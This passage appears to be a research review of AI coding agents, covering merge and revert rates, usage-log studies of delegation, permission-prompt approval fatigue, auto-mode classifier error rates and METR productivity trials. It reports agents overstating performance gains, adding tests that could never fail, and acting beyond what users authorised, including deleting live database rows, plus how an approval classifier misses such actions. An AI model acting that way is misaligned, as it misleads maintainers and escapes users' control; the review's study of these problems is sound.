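Projects usually don't explain why they reject an agent's pull request. Nakashima and colleagues read 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people, and found no explanation for 67.9 per cent of them. The share was slightly higher for agents (69.0 per cent) than for people (62.4 per cent).

When the researchers could identify why a pull request was rejected, the reason often had little to do with the quality of the code. In 9.2 per cent of the agents' rejected pull requests, the project had chosen another solution. Another 7.5 per cent had gone inactive, mostly because Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. Some users were only trying out an agent and never meant to merge the result. Bugs or broken compatibility explained 1.1 per cent of rejections for agents and 0.9 per cent for people. Bugs may have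 caused more rejections than these figures indicate, because a maintainer who finds one can close the pull request without explanation.

A few reasons for rejection appeared only for agents' pull requests. Eight were too large to review, seven of them from Claude Code. One project owner closed a Claude Code pull request and labeled it "SLOP" to shame the contributor. The record contained almost no other open distrust of AI code.

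Merged pull requests from agents can include human revisions. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study of Claude Code by Watanabe and colleagues, projects merged most of the pull requests, but nearly half of the merged ones needed human revision first. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises the same research and lists the main revisions as bug fixes, documentation and changes to meet a project's own standards. Projects also merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects. This comparison is fairer than most because the developer's standing with the project is the same on both sides.

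### Why a ranking by merge rate can mislead

An agent can beat a rival at every kind of task and still have a lower overall merge rate. In this invented example, each agent submits 100 pull requests:

| | Documentation | New features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 of 10 merged (90%) | 63 of 90 merged (70%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Agent B | 68 of 80 merged (85%) | 12 of 20 merged (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

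Agent A does better on both tasks, but its users mostly give it the harder one. Real agents also receive different mixes of work. In the data of Pinna and colleagues, bug fixes made up 41.6 per cent of Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5 per cent of Claude Code's.

Task type explains almost none of the widest gap in merge rates in AIDev, between Codex and Copilot. Using figures from Rahman and colleagues, we can apply Copilot's merge rate for each type of task to Codex's mix of tasks. This gives an overall rate of about 43 per cent, the same as Copilot's actual rate. Copilot's tasks may still have been harder within each type, since a "bug fix" can be anything from correcting a typing error to a week's investigation.

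A more likely explanation is that some users inspect the agent's work before they open a pull request. Copilot's agent opens a draft while it is still working, so its failed attempts appear on GitHub. Someone using Codex or Claude Code can read the result first and discard it. Suppose such a user discards 30 of 100 attempts and the project merges 56 of the remaining 70. The merge rate on GitHub would then be 80 per cent, although only 56 per cent of the attempts succeeded.

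The person who opens the pull request often also merges it. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster, using AIDev's data up to October 2025. Among the merged attempts, users merged their own agent's work in 81 per cent of cases for Codex, 84 per cent for Claude Code and 95 per cent for Cursor. Of 306 such merges, 209 took less than an hour, and 97 per cent of these fast merges had no written comment from a person.

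A merged pull request may not work as intended. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, used Codex to write a change that would stop the library from recalculating a sound's frequencies whenever a user zooms. The owner merged the 19-line change after four minutes. The new code checks whether it has already stored the frequencies for the current recording, but it never saves which recording they belong to. For decoded audio, the check always fails, so the library recalculates the frequencies as before.

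Acceptance rates also vary between projects. Projects that had previously merged no more than 40 per cent of agents' pull requests accepted 33 per cent of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90 per cent accepted 84 per cent. An agent used mainly in projects that merge most agents' pull requests will therefore rank higher by acceptance rate.

The code itself still had some influence on whether a fix was merged. Deletions made up 26 per cent of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15 per cent in rejected ones, and the difference held when comparing fixes from the same agent and the same repository. Maintainers seem to prefer fixes that replace existing code to ones that add a new mechanism beside it. Including tests made no detectable difference to acceptance.

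### What happens after the merge

Kraishan studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, of which people wrote 4,027. Kraishan tracked the merged ones for 90 days to find reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change.

Codex had a lower revert rate than people, at 6.1 per cent against 11.5 per cent, while Devin had a higher one, at 14.5 per cent. The rates for Copilot (12.5 per cent), Cursor (11.4 per cent) and Claude Code (10.5 per cent) were statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people. The difference between Codex and Devin was larger than the difference between most agents and people.

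The good result for Codex needs some caution, because at least 8,000 of the 17,756 pull requests behind its revert figure come from projects without any human comparison. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories, which contain only 9,750 agent pull requests. Kraishan detected reverts by looking for commits with a revert-style message that touched the pull request's most-changed file. This method can wrongly count the removal of a different change to that file, and it misses code that someone rewrote without such a message.

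Results for later edits are harder to interpret. Kraishan counted later commits to the most-changed file and divided them by the size of the original change. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. Much of this difference comes from dividing by size, because Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and the human median was 52. At those sizes, two or three later commits would produce either score. A more cautious conclusion is that none of the five agents' code clearly needed more follow-up work than human code.

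Kraishan looked for security weaknesses by searching the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for suspicious patterns, such as a password written directly into the code. Overall, 2.9 per cent of agents' pull requests contained at least one such pattern, compared with 4.6 per cent of people's. Passwords and other credentials appeared in 0.9 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 2.2 per cent of people's. Claude Code was the exception among the agents, with suspicious patterns in 9.5 per cent of its 241 analysed pull requests. This is probably due in part to their large size, since a match is more likely when more lines are searched. A match doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code, and this kind of search misses flaws that depend on how several parts of a program interact.

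Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared equal samples of 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and from people in Python projects. They looked for changes later found to have introduced a bug. Agents did about as well as people or better, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Together with Kraishan's results, this is fair evidence that merged agent code in popular projects was not unusually faulty in 2025. The evidence covers only code that someone chose to merge, and users may have given agents simpler tasks.

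A merged change can stay in the code for months without doing what its description claims. Qi and colleagues chose 30 merged performance fixes that they could build and measure, then timed the software before and after each one. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement and three improved speed by less than claimed. The other nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests did not cover. The researchers picked the sample for convenience and tested only agents' fixes, so these figures can't be used to estimate a rate for all such fixes or to compare agents with people.

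A separate, less thorough check covered 23 rejected fixes with a reported, measured improvement. The improvement was confirmed for six, partly confirmed for four and not confirmed for 13. One of the 13, for the build tool Rsbuild, was described as making a function two to seven times faster but made it slower. The test added with the fix allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that took the old code about 41 microseconds, so it would have passed even if the function had become 2,000 times slower.

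Agents added or edited tests in 37 per cent of their performance fixes, compared with 15 per cent for people in an earlier study, although that study covered different projects. Only 11 per cent of the agents' fixes included a test or benchmark of performance itself, so maintainers who want faster software need to measure the change themselves before merging it.

### Bot reviewers and the burden on maintainers

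As agents submit more code, some projects use other bots to review it. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compares the outcomes of agents' pull requests according to who commented on them. Its main comparison covers pull requests with comments but no formal approval or request for changes.

| Reviewers | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
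|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

This 23-point gap does not prove that bot review causes pull requests to fail, because maintainers may ignore pull requests they don't intend to merge. Bots still comment on any they are set up to check, so the lack of human interest would explain both the bot-only review and the failure. Some of the gap also comes from pull requests that were still open. Without them, the merge rates are 56 and 76 per cent.

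The mix of agents may also matter. Rahman and colleagues found that Copilot's pull requests received about ten times as many bot comments on average as any other agent's. A group of pull requests selected for bot comments is therefore likely to include many from Copilot, and projects merged only 43 per cent of Copilot's pull requests overall. Chowdhury and colleagues do not compare bot and human review for each agent separately.

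The researchers suspect that unhelpful comments cause the failures. In 60.2 per cent of the 98 bot-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging, fewer than a third of the comments contained words associated with serious problems. The researchers did not run the same analysis on the 127 merged ones, so it is unclear whether those had better comments. A project could settle the question by assigning bot or human reviewers at random.

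Bot review is not yet an adequate substitute for human attention, which maintainers already have to ration. About 90.6 per cent of the pull requests in Rahman and colleagues' data, and 98.2 per cent of those from Codex, have no review comments, so the review work falls on a small share of submissions. Among the pull requests for which Kraishan had review records, Copilot's received an average of 3.6 human reviews each. Claude Code's waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. None of these figures measures how many hours maintainers lose.

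AI contributions can shift work from the contributor to the reviewer, as happened in a project that improves the graphics of the video game Skyrim. Copilot proposed changing ten files to store certain data instead of looking it up repeatedly. A reviewer asked how much this would save in practice, and Copilot's agent replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The reviewer then asked the project's owner whether anyone had evidence that this part of the program was slow. The pull request was closed without being merged, four hours after it had opened. This shift of work is a common theme in developers' forum discussions about poor AI contributions, according to Farrag's summary of research by Baltes and colleagues.

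The merge and revert rates above describe agents from 2025 or earlier. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identifies 2.83 million pull requests by agents, but studies who reviews them. Farrag's data run to the end of September 2026 and include work by much newer models, but he studies reviewers' comments, not merge rates. He examined 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests and found that at least 6.5 per cent pointed to existing code outside the proposed change, such as a function the agent could have reused. These comments were more common in larger projects, but they increased with project size at a similar rate on human pull requests.

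## How much people delegate, according to usage logs

GitHub's public record begins when a pull request appears, so it does not show how long the agent worked, which commands a person approved, or how often someone stopped the agent and redirected it. Usage logs contain that information, but they mostly belong to the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic has published the most, all of it about its own models, and OpenAI has released some figures on its own staff. Each company measures its own product, chooses which results to publish, and earns more if customers delegate more work. A collection of public sessions assembled at Stanford University provides a partial check on Anthropic's figures.

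### How long agents work between messages

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent begins work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Most people were thus exchanging short messages with the agent rather than leaving it to work alone for hours.

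The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that it fell because newcomers changed the average, as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from holiday swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work. Turn length is an imperfect measure of delegation, because a faster model or several subagents working in parallel can finish the same job in a shorter turn.

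*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern outside Anthropic. It covers almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from public repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool made by the company Entire. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters who work in public, and about 16 per cent of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

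A person can send an agent short messages all day and still have it write all the code. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of the committed code rose from under 20 per cent in February 2026 to over 50 per cent in the most recent months. By an automatic scanner's count, commits from these sessions introduced 0.47 suspected security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The rates are not adjusted for differences between projects and tasks, so the agents may not be responsible for the whole gap.

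### Whether agents could handle more freedom

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more independence than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It notes that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually making use of abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compares its 99.9th percentile turn, then about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

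The comparison with METR's time horizon is weak evidence because turn length measures how long the agent runs, while the time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. If an agent takes half an hour to finish a task that would take a person five hours, its turn lasts only 30 minutes, even if the task is at the limit of its time horizon. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable.

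The other evidence also has more than one explanation. A gradual change in the mix of users or tasks could lengthen the longest turns just as smoothly as growing trust would. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the months of the internal comparison, so a better model may explain both the higher success rate and the fewer interventions. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to give one model the same tasks under loose and close supervision.

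OpenAI's experience suggests that people have good reasons to keep some control of long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that its researchers had given to agents in the previous six months. Over half of the successful tasks involved at least one human intervention. A classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded uncertain ones. Some of the tasks in which people intervened might have succeeded without help, since people may step in just to save time.

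The researchers delegated readily. By mid-August, their organisation was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and a growing number of its members ran four or more agents at once. If people with this much practice still intervene in most of the longer tasks that succeed, a lack of trust is probably not the only limit on delegation.

### Who makes the decisions

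Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures delegation by who makes the decisions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run.

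On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. These shares don't reflect how much each decision matters. In the stationer's invoice example, the agent chose to print rounded line amounts above an exact total. The accountant should have made that choice, even though it looks like a detail of execution.

Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average. It took about eight when users made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions. About 2 per cent of sessions came much closer to background work, averaging more than 100 actions per prompt, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

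Users also changed what they delegated. Fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent of sessions over the seven months, while operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20 per cent.

Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the results, so it used a classifier to assess from the transcript whether the user had achieved the goal fully, partly or not at all. It also defined a stricter measure, "verified success", which required a favourable verdict and at least one hard sign of success, such as a matching commit, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The analysis of success left out the 7.7 per cent of sessions that had no clear goal.

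Another classifier rated the user's knowledge of the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depends little on job title. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if she knows exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce and notices when it breaks one.

Users rated as novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions and at least partial success in 77 per cent. Those rated intermediate or higher reached verified success in 28 to 33 per cent and at least partial success in 91 to 92 per cent. Most of the improvement came from working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices' sessions ended in failure without a line of code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. These figures compare sessions with the same type of work, estimated value,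 month and subject, and users in the same broad occupational group. Having a programming job made a smaller difference. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30 per cent of sessions, and others in 26 per cent.

Knowledge of the subject probably does help, but the method may exaggerate how much, because the same behaviour can affect both the user's rating and the session's measured success. The classifier rates users partly on what they ask Claude to check. Someone who asks for tests is likely to get a higher rating and is also more likely to end the session with passing tests, which count as hard evidence of success. A user whom Claude often corrects gets a lower rating, and those corrections may also make the session look less successful.

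Such comparisons can depend heavily on the controls. Experts' prompts set off about 12 actions each and novices' about five, a difference of 140 per cent. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with only 9 per cent more actions, which compounds to about 41 per cent over the four steps from novice to expert.

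### The missing background work

The expertise study's main weakness for background agents is that it leaves out non-interactive use. Anthropic excluded "headless" sessions, in which a user or a script supplies a single prompt. Agents in CI jobs typically run this way. Anthropic also excluded use through third-party code editors and software development kits, which let other programs run the agent. Much of the excluded activity runs in automated pipelines, and Anthropic cannot follow it from start to finish as it can an ordinary session. Anthropic says the excluded use makes up a substantial share of activity.

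The 70 per cent share of planning decisions therefore applies only to people in conversation with an agent. In a scheduled run, a person may have made the main choices weeks earlier in an instruction file, or left nearly all of them to the agent. The turn lengths in the autonomy study also come only from interactive sessions.

The autonomy study also sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, which customers use to build their own agents. Only about half concerned software engineering. A human appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of all the calls. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper limits because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude also classified each call separately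 and had no information about whether a person reviewed the finished work.

### From approving to monitoring

In the autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

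*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, selected by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent said they had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

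The logs do not record whether people interrupt at the right moments. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 turns go wrong. A user who interrupts nine turns may have caught nine of the bad ones or none, and the interruption rate is 9 per cent in both cases. Anthropic's classification of the reasons for interrupting suggests that many interruptions have little to do with preventing mistakes. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32 per cent of interruptions, and 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14 per cent, users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

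Experience may not cause the change, either. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the beginning. They may also attempt harder tasks, which require more correction. Claude Code then required manual approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may simply reflect people changing that setting. The auto-approval figures are already out of date for interactive sessions, most of which now start in auto mode. Headless runs still start in Manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

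Users in the Stanford data mostly corrected the agent after it had finished a turn. They interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, but after about 46 per cent of their prompts they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Correcting the agent afterwards works well for code, which it can rewrite, but is too late if the agent has deleted a database or sent a password to an outside server.

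Agents could reduce the need for supervision by asking when they are unsure. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupt more often than Claude asks, with clarifying questions in about 3 per cent of turns. They appear to count only questions that Claude asks through a dedicated tool, which would miss any in its ordinary replies. Until the two groups use the same definition, it is hard to say how often an agent with unclear instructions asks instead of guessing.

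### Approval fatigue

Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic reported a figure of 97 per cent in August 2026. Anthropic takes such rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts because there are so many. The rates alone cannot prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve almost everything if nearly every command were harmless.

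In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers refused about 17 per cent of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Human review also added little to the automatic check, as testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode would have allowed.

People rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about preference, not safety. People also stepped in at this stage in the Stanford data, where the tool call that Claude Code uses to leave its planning mode made up 0.1 per cent of all calls but was the last call in 14.7 per cent of interrupted turns. A plan lets the user catch a misunderstanding before the agent changes anything, but it may not mention a risky command that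 the agent decides to run later.

Many users skip some or all permission prompts. Before auto mode became the default, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which in effect lets it run almost any command.

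In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type without close review, and the small difference from other developers was not statistically significant. A project that relies on code review therefore cannot assume that anyone checked the commands the agent ran.

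Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent approved actions with little scrutiny, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

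### How often automatic approval errs

Auto mode's classifier can block harmless actions or allow harmful ones. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, if errors are independent, a run of 200 harmless calls would have about a 55 per cent chance of at least one mistaken block. The agent can usually find another way to proceed, so most of these errors delay the task rather than end it.

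Missed dangers matter more, and the classifier let through 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

The rate of missed dangers depends partly on how many interruptions Anthropic is willing to cause. Auto mode first applies a fast filter, then has the classifier reason about any action the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of the real dangerous actions and flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless calls. The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through.

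In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" may not want it to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than skipping permission checks but arguably less safe than carefully reading every request.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The rate for auto mode would also look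 lower if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in that mode, even if the agent were no safer.

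## Experiments and surveys on developers' speed and learning

Usage logs record how long an agent worked, but not how long the same job would have taken without it. Researchers can estimate this with a randomised trial, in which they randomly choose which tasks or people get AI help, so that the groups are otherwise similar on average, and then compare the results.

Early trials of AI coding tools reported large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), developers asked to write a simple web server finished 55.8 per cent faster with GitHub Copilot than without it. Field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company later found a 26 per cent rise in completed tasks across 4,867 developers, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). But writing a small program from scratch is unlike working on a large, old codebase,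 and the number of completed tasks can rise simply because developers split their work into smaller pieces. METR designed a trial that avoided both problems.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. These projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

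Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. Because developers listed the tasks first, this assignment could not influence what they counted as a task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and recorded their own working time, including any revisions after review.

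METR measured the change in completion time as

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a positive value means that AI slowed people down. The estimate was +19 per cent, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and METR corrected for this.

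The developers thought AI made them faster. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, their average forecast before the trial implied 76 minutes with it, and their estimate afterwards implied 80. The measured result implies 119 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger speedups, to 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

The evidence for this misjudgement is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The interval extends down to 2 per cent, so the true slowdown may have been trivial, but even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from a 20 per cent saving. The 19 per cent figure came from the developers' own time records, so they could know how long their tasks took. They misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe once a task has been done with it.

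Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers expected too much of AI, knew their projects very well, and worked in large and complex codebases. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and only 4 per cent waiting for it. Cheating cannot explain the result, since METR found only three cases in 54 screen recordings of tasks without AI. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, and said the results were compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

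The trial is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. It also tested AI tools in general and did not isolate the effect of delegating a task to an agent. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes all earlier productivity research as covering only code completion and chat. This overlooks the agent in Cursor, but those studies still provide little evidence on background work.

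### The later trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when tools such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. METR again assigned tasks at random, but paid only $50 an hour.

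| Trial and group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative values mean faster work. Some secondary accounts reverse this, perhaps because METR described the result as a "speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, calls the returning developers' estimate "essentially unchanged" from the first trial, although it had moved from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster.

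Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR (2026) considers even the central estimates unreliable, for reasons it gives in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design*. An increasing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, and some of them stayed out of the trial. The lower pay probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

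Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. For example, a hypothetical developer might have ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI would save 5 minutes on each of six tasks and 50 minutes on each of the other four. The developer submits the first six and withholds the other four because they would be painful to do without AI.

| | Tasks | Time by hand | Time saved with AI | Saving |
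|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 6 | 600 minutes | 30 minutes | 5% |
| Withheld | 4 | 400 minutes | 200 minutes | 50% |
| All work | 10 | 1,000 minutes | 230 minutes | 23% |

The trial would measure a saving of 5 per cent, although the true figure is 23 per cent. More participants would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 23 per cent. The error depends on the share of tasks withheld. If the developer withheld only one task in ten, with the same savings per task, the true figure would be 9.5 per cent. The same arithmetic applies when the developers who gain most refuse to take part.

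An outside reanalysis supports part of METR's explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated an overall speedup of 6 per cent. The estimate was 12 per cent for tasks on which developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5 per cent for the rest. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of which tasks suit AI, and so which to withhold from the experiment. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not calculate how uncertain the estimates are. TFD also calculated that the overall speedup would be 20 per cent if half of the work was missing and would have gained about as much as the best cases in the data, but this figure depends almost entirely on those assumptions.

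Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the ones they finished would make working without AI look faster than it is. METR concludes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers. It thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

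### Timing work that runs in parallel

Developers in the later trial also found it hard to say how long a task had taken if they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR considered this a smaller problem than the missing tasks, but it is the most important one for background agents. Suppose a bug would take 40 minutes to fix by hand. A developer spends two minutes describing it to an agent, works on another project for 50 minutes, and then reviews the result for eight. The task took 60 minutes from start to finish, 50 per cent longer than by hand, but it needed only 10 minutes of the developer's attention, 75 per cent less than by hand.

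Both figures are correct. A customer waiting for the fix cares about the 60 minutes, while an employer paying for the developer's time cares more about the 10. If a trial does not specify how to count time, its results will mix the two measures.

METR is considering several new study designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay could persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would prevent developers from withholding any, but the work would be less realistic. METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce bias from which tasks developers submit but increase bias from who takes part, since fewer would accept a long period without AI. It would also make effects harder to detect, because developers differ widely.

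Combining existing studies is not yet a good alternative. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI assistants and developer productivity, found that researchers report completion time in seconds, minutes, hours, percentages or ratings on a scale. Even closely related results can therefore usually be compared only by direction (faster or slower), not by size.

### What workers believe they gain

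Survey respondents only have to imagine working without AI, which avoids the problem of having them do it. METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of the work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI.

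METR distinguishes speed from value because AI changes which tasks people choose. In its example, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic could truthfully claim to have worked 3.9 times as fast. But if the website was barely worth having, the week's work is hardly more valuable than it would have been without AI.

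Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the developers in the trial also felt a gain of about this size at the time. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup.

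METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only one of the seven cases led METR to conclude that agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work, and there it suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value.

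The respondents do not represent developers in general. METR found many of them through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

A threefold increase in speed would cut completion time by 67 per cent, far more than METR measured in either group of its later trial. Exaggeration by respondents probably explains some of the gap. But the survey also took place after the trial, and its respondents could count the tasks AI helps with most, which developers tended to withhold from the trial. Surveys can therefore overstate the benefit and trials understate it, so the true figure for heavy users of agents may be well above 18 per cent but well below 67.

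### Learning an unfamiliar library

Developers who use AI to finish work faster may learn less from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial that was part of Anthropic's research. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Anthropic's summary describes the group as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

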